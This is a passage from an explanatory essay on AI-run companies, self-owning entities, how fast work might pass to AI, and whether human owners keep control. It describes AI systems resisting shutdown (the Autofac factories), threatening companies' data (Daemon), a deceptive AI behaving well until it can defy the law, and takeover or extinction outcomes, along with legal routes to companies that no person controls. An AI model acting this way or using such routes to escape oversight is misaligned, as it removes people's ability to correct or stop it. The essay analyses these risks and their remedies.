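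The men ask it to shut the network down. It answers that the factories will stop only when their output duplicates what people make elsewhere. People make nothing, because the factories control all the equipment, and the network has already used up half a dozen basic minerals. The rule sounds sensible, since it ends production when nobody needs it, but the network prevents people from meeting the condition. A safer rule would stop the factories unless a person reauthorized them every year.

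The men then trick neighbouring factories into fighting over scarce materials. In the ruins of one, they find machinery sending out metal seeds that grow into miniature factories. In a 1976 note reproduced by the website Philip K. Dick Fans, Dick wrote that he had wondered whether fully automated factories might develop an instinct for survival.

In Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006), Matthew Sobol, a rich game designer with brain cancer, writes a program that watches the news for his obituary and then starts carrying out his plans. It recruits people, partly through an online game, and pays them for jobs whose purpose they often don't know. It also breaks into companies' computers and threatens to destroy their data. With its owner dead, nobody has the authority to stop the program, but it depends on people for nearly all its physical work. It also relies heavily on responses that Sobol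 prepared in advance, so a real program like this would probably fail when something happened that its author hadn't foreseen.

Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003) begins in a burger restaurant, where software tells the staff through headsets what to do, one small step at a time. The software takes over the managers' work long before robots can do the cleaning. Robots later replace the staff, and many unemployed people end up in bleak government housing. The restaurant chain still belongs to its owners, who keep the savings, so a company can replace both its workers and its managers without its owners losing anything.

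Manfred Macx, the hero of Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), wants to "set the companies free". He creates a network of software-run companies that own one another, so tracing the owner of one leads only to another company. These companies still need courts to recognise their property. Decades later, their software successors need nothing from people and trade in an "Economics 2.0" that ordinary humans can't take part in. Crooked Timber's *Concluding Unscientific Posthuman to the Singularitarian Fragments* (2009) describes this as a stage of evolution that consumes the people who started it. The literary scholar Marszalski (2021) reads the novel as speculation about who could take part in a future economy, and on what conditions.

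### A taxi, a forest and a fund

In 2013 Mike Hearn, a developer of the digital currency Bitcoin, described a driverless taxi that would own itself. It would collect fares, pay for its own fuel and repairs, and hire programmers to improve its software. When it had saved enough, it would buy another taxi. A bank won't open an account for a car, but the taxi could use Bitcoin, because any person or program with the right secret key can spend bitcoins.

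Such a fleet would probably grow slowly. Suppose a taxi costs $40,000, lasts five years and earns $10,000 a year after operating costs. It must save $8,000 a year to replace itself, which leaves $2,000 a year for expansion, so it would need 20 years to buy a second taxi. Hearn expected self-owning taxis to charge low fares because they had no owner to pay, and lower fares would leave even less for expansion.

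The artists Paul Seidler, Paul Kolling and Max Hampshire proposed a self-owning forest, terra0, in 2016. A program would sell licences to cut timber, using aerial pictures to decide how many trees the forest could spare. The founders would in effect sell the forest its own land on credit. The forest would repay them from the licence income and then buy more land.

Both ideas depend on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep so that no single person can change it. DAOs, the software-run organisations in one version of Critch's production web, also depend on a blockchain. In most real DAOs, people still vote on what the program does. *How to Count AIs* notes that Wyoming and Tennessee have passed laws recognising DAOs.

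People can sometimes overrule even the program. In 2016 a hacker took about $50 million worth of digital currency from an investment fund, The DAO. Most of the people who ran the underlying network, Ethereum, then agreed to reverse the theft by changing its records.

| Example | How it gets free of its owners | What it still needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| *Autofac* | War destroys the knowledge of how to control it | Consumers to supply |
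| *Daemon* | Its creator dies | Physical work |
| *Manna* | It doesn't | Workers until robots replace them, and customers |
| *Accelerando* | Companies own one another | Courts at first, later nothing |
| Hearn's taxi | It keeps its own earnings | Passengers, mechanics, programmers and a legal owner |
| The terra0 forest | It buys itself from its founders | Timber buyers, loggers and a legal owner |

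The last two rows include a legal owner because public registers record cars and land under the name of a person or an organisation. A secret key is enough to control bitcoins, but not a car or land.

### Bayern's memberless company

The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that existing law can supply the organisation. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC). Its owners, or members, aren't personally responsible for its debts, and they can write most of its internal rules themselves in an "operating agreement". Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives four steps, which would work like this for Hearn's taxi:

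1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the taxi's software decides.
3. She transfers the taxi and the rights to its software to the company.
4. She leaves, and the company has no members.

The company can now own the taxi, sign contracts, sue and be sued. The software doesn't have to be very intelligent, but somebody must answer lawsuits, because a court can rule against a company that fails to respond. The founder could solve this in advance by hiring a lawyer whose only power is to defend the company. Regulators would still have authority over the company, and the state could still try to dissolve it.

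### Would a court allow it?

Matt Scherer, another legal writer, objects to the fourth step. He argues that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member leaves, partly because New York law defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition doesn't override the rest of a law, and that the same law lets an LLC survive for a time without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default time limit on finding some.

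Under a model law that several states have used, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads the law as letting the operating agreement change that period. Even after dissolving, a company can take years to settle its affairs, and during that time it can still own property and go to court.

The provisions for LLCs without members help people who set up "shelf" companies for later use. Bayern admits that a shelf company differs from one that software runs indefinitely. A judge could give that difference more weight than Bayern does and conclude that legislators never meant to allow a permanently ownerless company.

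Bayern thinks judges would hesitate, because the question would reach them late. In his example, a robot's company buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover who owns it and sue. It isn't clear what harm they have suffered, or who should get the house if the court dissolves the company. This is a good argument against the neighbours' suit, but it would matter less if the state sued, since the state wouldn't have to show that the company had harmed it.

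If a court did insist on members, Bayern has two other methods. In the first, which also appears in *Accelerando*, a founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then leaves both. She gives up her claim to ownership by leaving, whereas Alexander expected ownership to trace back to whoever put in the original money.

The second method keeps human members but takes away their power. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and paid a small sum to join. Any change needs 990 votes, and 20 members have promised, for a little extra money, to vote against everything. Nothing can change unless at least 10 of the 20 break their promise. Four supporters of the project could achieve much the same by requiring unanimity and promising one another not to interfere.

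A founder could also name a member who doesn't exist. Operating agreements are private, so a court would have to discover the lie before it could act on it. And only one state has to accept the arrangement, because the others generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

A more practical obstacle is that the owners have to give the company away. At the parts supplier, the founder would have to give up her 60%, and her relatives the rest. Few owners of a profitable business would do that. A company that owns itself is more likely to be founded by people who want something other than profit. Bayern suggests, for example, a fund that makes grants to people whose mathematical proofs a computer can check.

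### LoPucki's warning

Criminals might also have a reason to give a company away. LoPucki argues in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies with no human controllers would do best in crime, because nobody could arrest or punish the software in charge. The software could copy itself and sacrifice the copies, and it could set up more companies and put other programs in control of them. One of his examples is a company that matches assassins with customers and launders its fee through layers of other companies.

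LoPucki identifies four weaknesses in company law. Software can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries. A company can quickly move to a place with different rules. Governments, particularly in the United States, often don't know who controls the companies they register. They also compete to attract companies, which Davis mentions too. Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) quotes his warning that taking these powers away from software would require amending thousands of laws.

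Someone checking a company register probably wouldn't discover that a company has no members. According to *How to Count AIs*, a Delaware LLC's formation papers must give the address of its registered office and the details of an agent who accepts legal documents, but not the names of its owners. By March 2025 the federal government had also exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting who really owned them.

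LoPucki is right about the secrecy, but criminals can already hide behind ordinary shell companies. If software ran the company, police who uncovered it might find no boss to arrest. They could still seize its money, switch off its computers and arrest the assassins.

### Rules that directors must be human

Delaware requires human directors. Britain requires a company to have at least one, and in Germany only a human can be the managing director of a GmbH, the usual form for a small or medium-sized company. An American LLC doesn't need a board, which makes it more useful for Bayern's purpose.

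Requiring a human director gives a court someone to hold responsible and the company someone who could refuse an order. But the founder of the parts supplier would still meet that requirement at stage 5, when she signs whatever the software recommends. If software-run companies held most of the shares, they could also vote out a director who disobeyed. Delaware law prevents the simplest version of this by barring a corporation from voting its own shares through another corporation it controls.

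### A company form for AI agents

LoPucki would keep software from controlling companies. By contrast, the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents dealing with the public should eventually be required to act through a special kind of company.

In the paper's opening example, set in 2030, a customer lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision or whose instructions it was following.

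AI agents run the proposed "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, but identifiable people must own it, so it cannot own itself. An A-corp can hold property, make contracts and be sued. A public register lists its owners and the digital keys that prove an action is the A-corp's.

The owner gives the main key to an AI manager, which can issue limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with one of these agents can check its permission against the register almost instantly. In the internet example, the agents that examined nearby networks would have had permission to look but not to connect, and investigators could have traced any connection to the A-corp that authorised it.

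An owner would normally risk only what she had put into the A-corp. A court could make her pay more if she had left the company with too little money, mixed its money with her own or ordered the wrongdoing herself.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib also want the law to influence the agents directly. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so a fine makes its goal harder to reach even if the agent doesn't care about the law. An A-corp's manager also has a reason to share its main key only with agents that have the same goals, since any other agent could spend everything the A-corp has. A-corps whose managers chose the wrong agents would run out of money and close.

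This conflicts with human ownership. An owner can take all the money out as dividends and shut the A-corp down, and agents that expect this have less reason to protect its money. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib suggest that an owner might let successful agents spend some of the profits on their own goals, as a kind of salary. But the owner's control over the money would shrink as the agents' share grew.

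They don't expect voluntary use to be enough. A pedestrian can't check an AI-driven car's registration before it hits her, and money launderers would prefer not to check the agents they use. Businesses would therefore have to verify the agents they dealt with, as banks verify their customers. If A-corps moved to countries with weaker rules, the United States could deny them access to its markets and computing power. This partly answers LoPucki, because a company gains less from registering elsewhere if the rules apply wherever it trades.

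A deceptive AI might behave well until its A-corp was rich enough to defy the law. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that courts can see and confiscate an A-corp's property, and that an AI with a legal way to get richer has more to lose by rebelling. Other A-corps that profit from trade would also have a reason to help stop it. These safeguards work only while the state and its allies are stronger than the rebelling AI. In Critch's story, people discover the danger after the companies' facilities have become too well defended to shut down.

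Their answer to gradual disempowerment is that someone will profit from automation anyway, and without A-corps it may be a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. A tax might discourage AI agents less than it discourages people, who can choose leisure over work. Voters could also ban A-corps from critical industries, or let them grow only after they have a record of good behaviour.

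These remedies depend on the same voters and governments that Kulveit and colleagues expect to lose influence. A public register could still help measure how much of the economy AI controls, which is the first thing Kulveit and colleagues ask for.

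## In what order, how fast and why does the handover happen?

Governments would have more or less time to set up safeguards, such as a register of AI-run companies, depending on how quickly companies hand over their work and why. The scenarios disagree about both, and other writers have widened the range. *A brief history of the automated corporation*, a fictional history written as if in 2041, describes a handover that takes about 15 years. In Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), AI causes mass office layoffs and a financial crisis within about two years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect change to take decades and people to stay in control.

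| Scenario | First function automated | Last human role | Robots needed? | Time from start to finish | Driving force | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production web, main version | Management | Directors who can't judge the business | Yes | Years, without exact dates | Competition between companies | Humans die out |
| Production web, fast version | Dealmaking | Building houses | Yes | About 2 years | Competition between companies | Humans die out |
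| Gradual disempowerment | Any work AI does more cheaply | Voting and holding office, with little influence | For physical work | No dates | Competition between companies and between states | People permanently lose influence |
| Intelligence curse | Entry-level office work | Chief executive | Not in offices | No end date | Cost-cutting under pressure from shareholders and rivals | States and companies have little reason to invest in people |
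| *AI 2027* | Coding | Approving what AI recommends | Only after research is automated | About 9 months inside one company | Feedback within AI research, and rivalry with China | Extinction, or control by a small group |
| BCG's AI-only firm | Digital work, such as software and marketing | Founders who set the mission and sign | Not at first | Perhaps 5 or 15 years until the first one | Owners' choice | AI-only firms compete with ordinary ones |
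| Em economy | Work of top experts | Investor | For physical work | A year or two for the whole era | Cheap copying and competition | Humans live on their investments |
| Self-owning taxi | Driving | Mechanics, programmers and a legal owner | The car is one | No dates | Founder's choice | A company without an owner |
| *A brief history of the automated corporation* | Routine tasks | Board members, whom the law requires | From the late 2030s | About 15 years | Competition on price | Most new companies are AI-run, under regulation |
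| Citrini Research | Software and other office work | Top-level coordination and matters of taste | No | About 2 years | Competition and cost-cutting | Recession and financial crisis |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Low-risk tasks | Specifying and supervising AI's work | For physical work | Decades | Market demand, slowed by organisations | People stay in control |

### Which jobs go first?

Drago and Laine start with junior office staff. In the main version of the production web, management goes first, because much of a manager's work is reading messages and accounts and telling people what to do next. *AI 2027* starts with programmers because OpenBrain wants faster research more than a smaller wage bill.

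Each order may be right for a different kind of company. A law firm could stop hiring trainees while a delivery company keeps its drivers and lets software manage them, as DoorDash already does.

"Management" also covers many tasks. A reader of *Looking back from 2041*, a story posted on a forum, pointed out that assigning tasks and tracking deadlines is very different from setting strategy. A small company that can't afford a project manager might gladly use a mediocre AI one. AI would then start managing people there before it had replaced anyone.

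The order matters because it determines who is left to object. If AI replaces junior staff first, executives can still stop the handover, but nobody is learning to succeed them. If it replaces managers first, the company still has workers who can strike or leak documents. If AI research is automated first, AI may become far more capable before courts and regulators have dealt with a single AI-run firm.

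The best evidence so far is for the bottom-up order, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an employment shortfall in payroll records mainly among young workers. In a management-first handover, companies would employ fewer managers but keep hiring people for them to manage. In a research-first handover, AI laboratories would speed up sharply while most other employers changed little. Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research could be an early sign of this, and it is compatible with a bottom-up handover elsewhere.

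The scenarios also depend on robots to different degrees. If useful general-purpose robots arrived ten years late, OpenBrain could still automate its research and the office workers in Citrini's scenario could still lose their jobs. But the companies in the production web would go on needing people to mine, build and repair things, and those people could refuse to do the work.

### Why do the timescales differ so much?

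The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The nine months in *AI 2027* cover one company that builds its own AI, employs experts in using it and needs no new machinery. Robot factories spread through the wider economy only later. BCG's 5 or 15 years is the time until the first AI-only firm appears, and other firms could take much longer to follow. Critch's fast version covers the whole world in about two years, but its factories take only six hours to assemble.

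The writers also disagree about whether AI will greatly speed up its own development and whether companies can use a new ability soon after it appears. If AI speeds up its own development but companies are slow to use it, a few laboratories could have extraordinary systems while the parts supplier is still checking quotations by hand.

In the slowest scenarios, the handover may never finish. In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, developers run short of good training data, and fitting AI into a complicated business takes years of customisation, security reviews and staff training. In one of its endings, AI is just another tool by 2029, which would put most companies at about stage 2. Progress levels off by late 2026 in this scenario, which didn't happen, but the obstacles to using AI inside a company could still be as large as CFG supposed.

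### A slow handover, seen from 2041

*A brief history of the automated corporation*, narrated by an imaginary future historian, describes AI entering companies piece by piece rather than as the sort of artificial employee people once expected. During the mid- to late 2020s, workers get used to asking AI for help, and companies collect data on exactly what they want from each task. Managers then rearrange the work into forms that software handles well. Most steps need only a specialised program that runs briefly and stops.

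In the early to mid-2030s, companies start using AI to decide which parts of the work to automate next. Human experts monitor these systems closely at first, but software can soon do most of the monitoring. People keep only the high-level decisions about how the processes fit together.

The first companies with no human workers appear in 2032. They are mostly gimmicks and not very successful, and their human boards have to do much of the work managers normally do. But they prove that such a company can exist, and over the next few years many ordinary firms automate their whole management. These firms have a human board at the top, some people doing jobs that suit people, and almost no one in between. Companies that are slow to automate can't match their prices, and many close in the mid- and late 2030s. The job losses make many people unhappy.

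Cheap general-purpose robots come only in the late 2030s, so many people in physical jobs keep them for years after their managers have gone.

By 2041, AI systems propose and build most new companies. Every country except two small ones still requires a human board, and some also require human officers. The people in these posts increasingly let AI do their work, so a company can move from stage 4 to stage 5 without breaking these requirements. A few companies have no human control even in theory, but they make up a tiny part of the economy.

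The results are mostly tolerable. On average, the automated companies do much less legally actionable harm than the companies they replaced. The biggest firms have the most data on what makes a business succeed, so they are best at starting new ones. They grow into huge conglomerates until regulators break them up. Regulators are more willing to do this than they used to be, because splitting an automated company usually wastes less than splitting one run by people.

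Some automated companies break the law systematically. After a series of scandals in 2036, the United States and the European Union make AI providers liable if their services help a client commit an offence. The main providers then refuse such work, and small firms offer less capable systems without such limits. When a client is caught, the small firm goes bankrupt, but its owners still profit on average. Estonia automates its regulators so they can keep up. Most countries don't, partly because of well-organised lobbying that is probably automated itself. Some researchers also worry that companies running the same management software could all fail at once.

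*Looking back from 2041* comes with a note that it isn't a prediction. Its most doubtful assumption is that AI becomes good enough to run companies and then takes many years to transform research. In the story, technological progress in the early 2030s is only 1.5 to 2 times as fast as in the early 2020s. Another reader objected that if AI greatly speeds up its own development, this kind of company could be out of date almost as soon as it became popular.

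Some of the dates already look late. In the story, AI doesn't plan what to automate until the 2030s, but Replit's Missions now let agents plan their own work. However, the story's date is for widespread use, and a product launch is little evidence of that.

### Why adoption can lag behind ability

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why widespread use may take so long. They separate inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people and organisations to use the product. Each step has its own limits on speed, so a sudden jump in what AI can do need not suddenly change how companies use it.

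Their main historical example is electricity, which had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Installing electric power didn't make factories much more efficient. The large gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing hiring and training.

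Safety concerns also slow the handover. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, since simple models are easier to check. A more complex model can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, though the tool was meant to warn doctors before that point.

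Companies also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. An AI system might be able to price a valve housing but have no information that one customer's drawings always leave out a measurement. It would have to learn this on the job, separately at each company, and its mistakes would cost money. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could learn in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of practice because a crash on a real road can kill someone.

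Counting users can make adoption look faster than it is, because people can try AI without relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are now old, but the distinction still matters.

Kapoor and Narayanan defended their view of jobs again in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* The writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is much more dangerous than they do, agrees with them about jobs. He noted that economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks, but the evidence for whole economies was still early and mixed.

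The argument is strongest for companies that already exist, because a new company has no old habits to change. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that an attacker can misuse a new AI ability without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. An honest startup has somewhat less freedom, because it has to win customers and satisfy regulators. But if AI-run newcomers took 10% of the old companies' remaining customers each year, they would have just over half the market after seven years, even if none of the old companies changed. That pace is much faster than electrification but much slower than the pace in *AI 2027*.

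AI developers also face fewer of these obstacles than their customers do. They can try a model before its release, and they employ the people who know it best. A handover could therefore take months at an AI developer and decades in the rest of the economy. The length of that gap depends largely on whether the developer's AI could then remove the obstacles elsewhere. It could help redesign factories and write down what staff know, but drug trials and court cases would still take time.

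Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control because supervising AI will become a growing part of their work. They admit that a person who has to approve every decision tends either to approve them without proper checks or to lose to a less careful rival. So they rely more on audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and on customers' dislike of AI that makes mistakes. They again cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence.

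That is more reassuring about crashes, which are easy to see, than about a chief executive who gradually stops thinking. According to the forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, Narayanan has described a foreseeable future in which chief executives could hand AI most or all of their big decisions. If that is possible, slow adoption might delay stage 5 without preventing it.

The slow view would be more credible if companies kept reporting large gains on single tasks while their staffing and profits changed little until they reorganised. It would be hard to defend if ordinary firms in many industries removed whole layers of management within a year or two of a new model's release.

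### What drives the handover?

A good way to tell the driving forces apart is to ask what would happen if one company refused to go further. In the production web, the driving force is competition. A rival would take the company's customers, so only a rule that applied to every company would help. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies have often competed by cutting safety, including in steamboats, meatpacking and aviation, and that such races stop once regulation makes companies pay for the harm. Their argument excludes military AI.

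A refusal by OpenBrain would matter more, because feedback within AI research is the main driver in *AI 2027*, and only a few companies could start it. The sign of this feedback would be research that keeps accelerating even when a laboratory's chips and staff grow no faster than before.

If the handover depends on the owners' choice, a company that refuses carries on with its human staff. The founder of Hearn's taxi company gives it away because she wants to, and BCG's executives can decide whether to set up an automated business. Under state rivalry, a company may not be free to refuse, because its government fears falling behind another country. The remedy is then an agreement between governments, as in Plan A. If governments loosened their rules each time a rival did, that would be evidence that rivalry between states drives the handover. A treaty that held would be evidence that people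 can overcome this rivalry.

Real decisions usually mix these forces. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of them unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. He chose to make the cuts, but he also expected his competitors to do the same.

Comparing monopolies with firms that have many rivals could help show whether companies automate mostly because of competition or because their owners like the savings. If competition is the main force, firms with many rivals should automate faster than monopolies and firms with very loyal customers. The number of rivals shouldn't make much difference if the main reason is savings.

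### The layoff trap

Competition can push companies to automate even when all of them would be better off if none did. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows this with a model in which workers are also customers.

In a hypothetical industry of ten companies, each pays its workers $40 million a year, and AI could do the same work for $30 million. If one company automated, it would save $10 million, but its former workers would spend $30 million less on the industry's products, even after some of them found other work. That loss would fall equally on all ten companies. The company that automated would therefore lose only $3 million in sales and gain $7 million overall, while each of the other nine would lose $3 million.

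All ten companies face the same choice, so all ten automate. Each saves $10 million but loses $30 million, so it ends up $20 million worse off than if nobody had automated. The workers also lose their jobs.

In the simplest version of the model, a company automates when

s > ℓ/N

where s is what it saves, ℓ is the spending that disappears and N is the number of companies. With ten companies, 10 is greater than 3. With two companies, each would lose $15 million by automating, so neither would do it. A monopolist would bear the whole $30 million. More competition makes the trap worse, although people usually expect competition to protect customers.

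In Critch's story, companies automate to avoid falling behind. In this model, a company gains by automating even if every rival promises not to, and every rival could gain by breaking that promise. All ten owners can see exactly what is coming, but that doesn't stop them from automating.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use the model to test remedies. A basic income would give people more to spend, but each company would still gain $7 million by automating. A 20% tax on profits would only cut the gain to $5.6 million. Giving workers a share of the profits would help somewhat, and retraining would solve the problem only if the workers found jobs that paid as well as their old ones. The remedy that works fully is a tax on automation itself, equal to the harm a company does to its rivals, which is $27 million in the example.

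The owners' losses depend on AI being only a little cheaper than people. If AI could do the work for $5 million, each company would save $35 million and lose $30 million in sales, so its owners would be $5 million better off even after every company had automated. Only the workers would lose. But if some jobs are harder to automate than others, companies can still automate more than is good for them as a group.

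The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. But even if the owners of the ten companies spent the whole $10 million there, sales would still fall by $20 million. Money that leaves one industry can go to another, however, such as chipmaking or power station construction. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the problem to be worse with several industries, since layoffs in each would reduce spending in all the others. They argue this without modelling it, and it is the weakest part of their case for the economy as a whole.

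They say that falling profits during mass layoffs would support their theory, because cheaper production normally raises profits and the fall would be hard to explain in another way. The places to look for this are industries with many competitors and very capable AI, such as customer support and software services. In March 2026 they wrote that layoffs had not yet reached the necessary scale and speed.

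### A crisis in 2028?

Citrini Research's story, published on February 22, 2026, is an imaginary memo to investors dated June 2028. By then, American unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. The firm wrote it with Alap Shah, who had the idea, and called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

The trouble starts with software companies. Their customers can easily build their own programs with AI, so they demand discounts. They also lay off staff, and a customer that cuts 15% of its workforce cancels 15% of its software licences. The software companies respond by cutting their own staff and buying more AI. Each decision is sensible for the company that makes it, but together these decisions spread the layoffs to every business with a lot of office workers.

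In 2027, AI agents that shop for people begin to find the cheapest seller every time, which ruins companies that relied on customers buying out of habit. Laid-off professionals take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber, and newcomers like her push down other drivers' pay. People like her used to account for a large part of the country's spending. Software companies default on their loans, markets crash in November 2027, and by mid-2028 investors are asking whether even the safest borrowers can pay their mortgages.

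Citrini gives an example of how companies could spend more on AI during a recession. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI bill has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

Shares fell after the essay came out. The newsletter *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* blamed the essay for an 821-point drop in the Dow Jones index and a nearly 13% fall in IBM's share price. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Investors' alarm shows that they found the story plausible enough to act on, but it is very weak evidence that the story will come true.

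Two days after the essay, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities replied with *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) sets out his objections. Flight first noted that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before, and that daily use of AI at work was "unexpectedly stable" in surveys. This evidence counts against a collapse in early 2026, but it doesn't rule out a freeze on junior hiring, which the payroll records still showed in June.

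Flight also argued that AI can improve itself faster than companies can adopt it. Replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power, and the extra demand would raise its price. Companies would keep people wherever computing cost more than they did. The same comparison limits wages in Restrepo's model, so expensive computing would protect people's jobs only as long as they were willing to work for less than the price of the computing needed to replace them.

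Flight's strongest objection is that when companies produce more at lower cost, prices fall, so people can buy more, and owners spend or invest their profits. Total demand would collapse only if wages disappeared and owners did almost nothing with their gains. In Citrini's own example, staff lose $30 million, but AI suppliers receive an extra $15 million and the company keeps the other $15 million, if its sales hold up. Some of that money will pay for data centres and the people who build them.

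This makes a permanent collapse in demand unlikely, but it does less to rule out a temporary crisis. A product manager in San Francisco who loses her job could default on her mortgage long before spending on a data centre in Texas leads to a new job for her.

Flight's last argument is historical. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would lead to a 15-hour working week. Productivity rose as he expected, but people wanted new things, and making them created new work. Citrini answers that those new jobs all needed a human, while AI could do many of the next ones. Past inventions can't settle this, because none of them could also learn the new jobs.

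Output per person could also grow while wages stagnate, a less dramatic outcome than either a crash or steadily rising wages. This happened in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, a period the economist Robert Allen named the "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who had described it. Lichtenberg reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised the idea with Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times*, who had criticized Citrini but thought a more nuanced version of its scenario might be defensible. A modern pause could last for decades without a financial crisis, and most people would still have jobs.

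In November 2026, researchers reported a shortfall in American white-collar jobs that is far less severe than Citrini's crisis. But the crash in that scenario comes a year later, so it is too early to call it wrong. Mass layoffs of well-paid office workers, followed by missed mortgage payments in cities such as San Francisco and Seattle, would favour Citrini. Growing profits with stagnant wages and low unemployment would point to another Engels' pause. If wages rose with productivity and laid-off office workers soon found jobs that paid as well, Flight would be right.

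## Do human shareholders keep control at the end?

Flight expects the owners of AI to spend or invest their profits, which assumes that the profits still reach them. In most of the scenarios, people own the automated companies, at least on paper. But ownership normally gives a person three things, and she can lose one and keep the others. She has title if the law recognises her as the owner, income if she receives the profits and can spend them, and direction if the company changes course when she tells it to.

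At the parts supplier, the founder has title, income and control. Her relatives own 40% of the shares, which gives them title and income, but she can outvote them. By stage 5 she has hardly more control than they do, because she signs whatever the software recommends and collects her dividend. At stage 6 the dividend may stop too, because the agents spend the profits on more lathes. She would still have all her shares, whereas a government that seized the factory would take title, income and control at once.

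Shareholders can keep their legal ownership and income while losing control over what the company does. People who expect them to do well are often thinking of the ownership and income, while people who expect them to lose are often thinking of the control, so both groups can be right about the same company.

### The case that owners do well

In *Prefer law to values* (2009), Robin Hanson compares living among robots far more capable than people to retiring abroad. A retiree looks for a country with low prices, people she likes and little crime. She mainly needs the people there to leave her savings alone. She wouldn't seek out a country whose people were short, stupid and sickly, or care much how they answered a survey about their values. Hanson thinks people could prosper for a long time among robots if the robots kept the peace with them using the same law they used among themselves.

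*Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016) adds that humans would have allies among ems, which are copied human minds. Old ems retire and run slowly, so a war or revolution among fast ems would threaten the retirees as much as it would threaten humans. Hanson considers such upheavals the main long-run risk. AI software that never retires would not give humans these allies.

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AI systems might respect property even when they could easily seize it. If a group of them took everything people owned, each AI would have to fear that it was next. There would also be less to buy, because others would stop working and investing. He gives the example of Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the law and take it, gaining about $3,000 per person, but they don't. In the AXRP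 podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says the argument works even if AI has no use for human labour and people live entirely on their investments.

AI systems would have little reason to fear that their own property would be seized next if they agreed to take property only from humans. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, notes that groups with a lot of wealth and little power have often had their property seized. Alaskans, by contrast, are fellow citizens with votes in Congress, and the other states would find it hard to explain why Alaska was a special case.

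Drago and Laine expect existing owners to gain. Investors can easily buy factories today, but they have trouble buying talent. They often can't tell who is good, the best people are rare, and many of those people care more about their work than about pay. With AI, a company could copy its best researcher, run the copies cheaply and assign them any task. An investment fund could create hundreds of AI-run startups without looking for human founders. People who started with nothing would have few ways to rise, except perhaps in politics, and those who already had capital would keep a permanent advantage.

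In Drago and Laine's best case, society resembles a richer, more unequal Norway in which nobody's position changes much. For example, a family might be powerful because an uncle once worked at OpenAI. In a worse case, a few AI trillionaires become a permanent aristocracy. Both cases require AI systems to keep working for whoever pays for them.

### "Capital in the 22nd Century"

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who imagined the AI-run Google, reach a similar conclusion by drawing on the work of the economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns.

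Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so as the rich saved more, returns fell and wages rose. But if robots can do all the work, each new robot is useful without a worker, however many robots there already are, and nearly all income goes to the people who own them.

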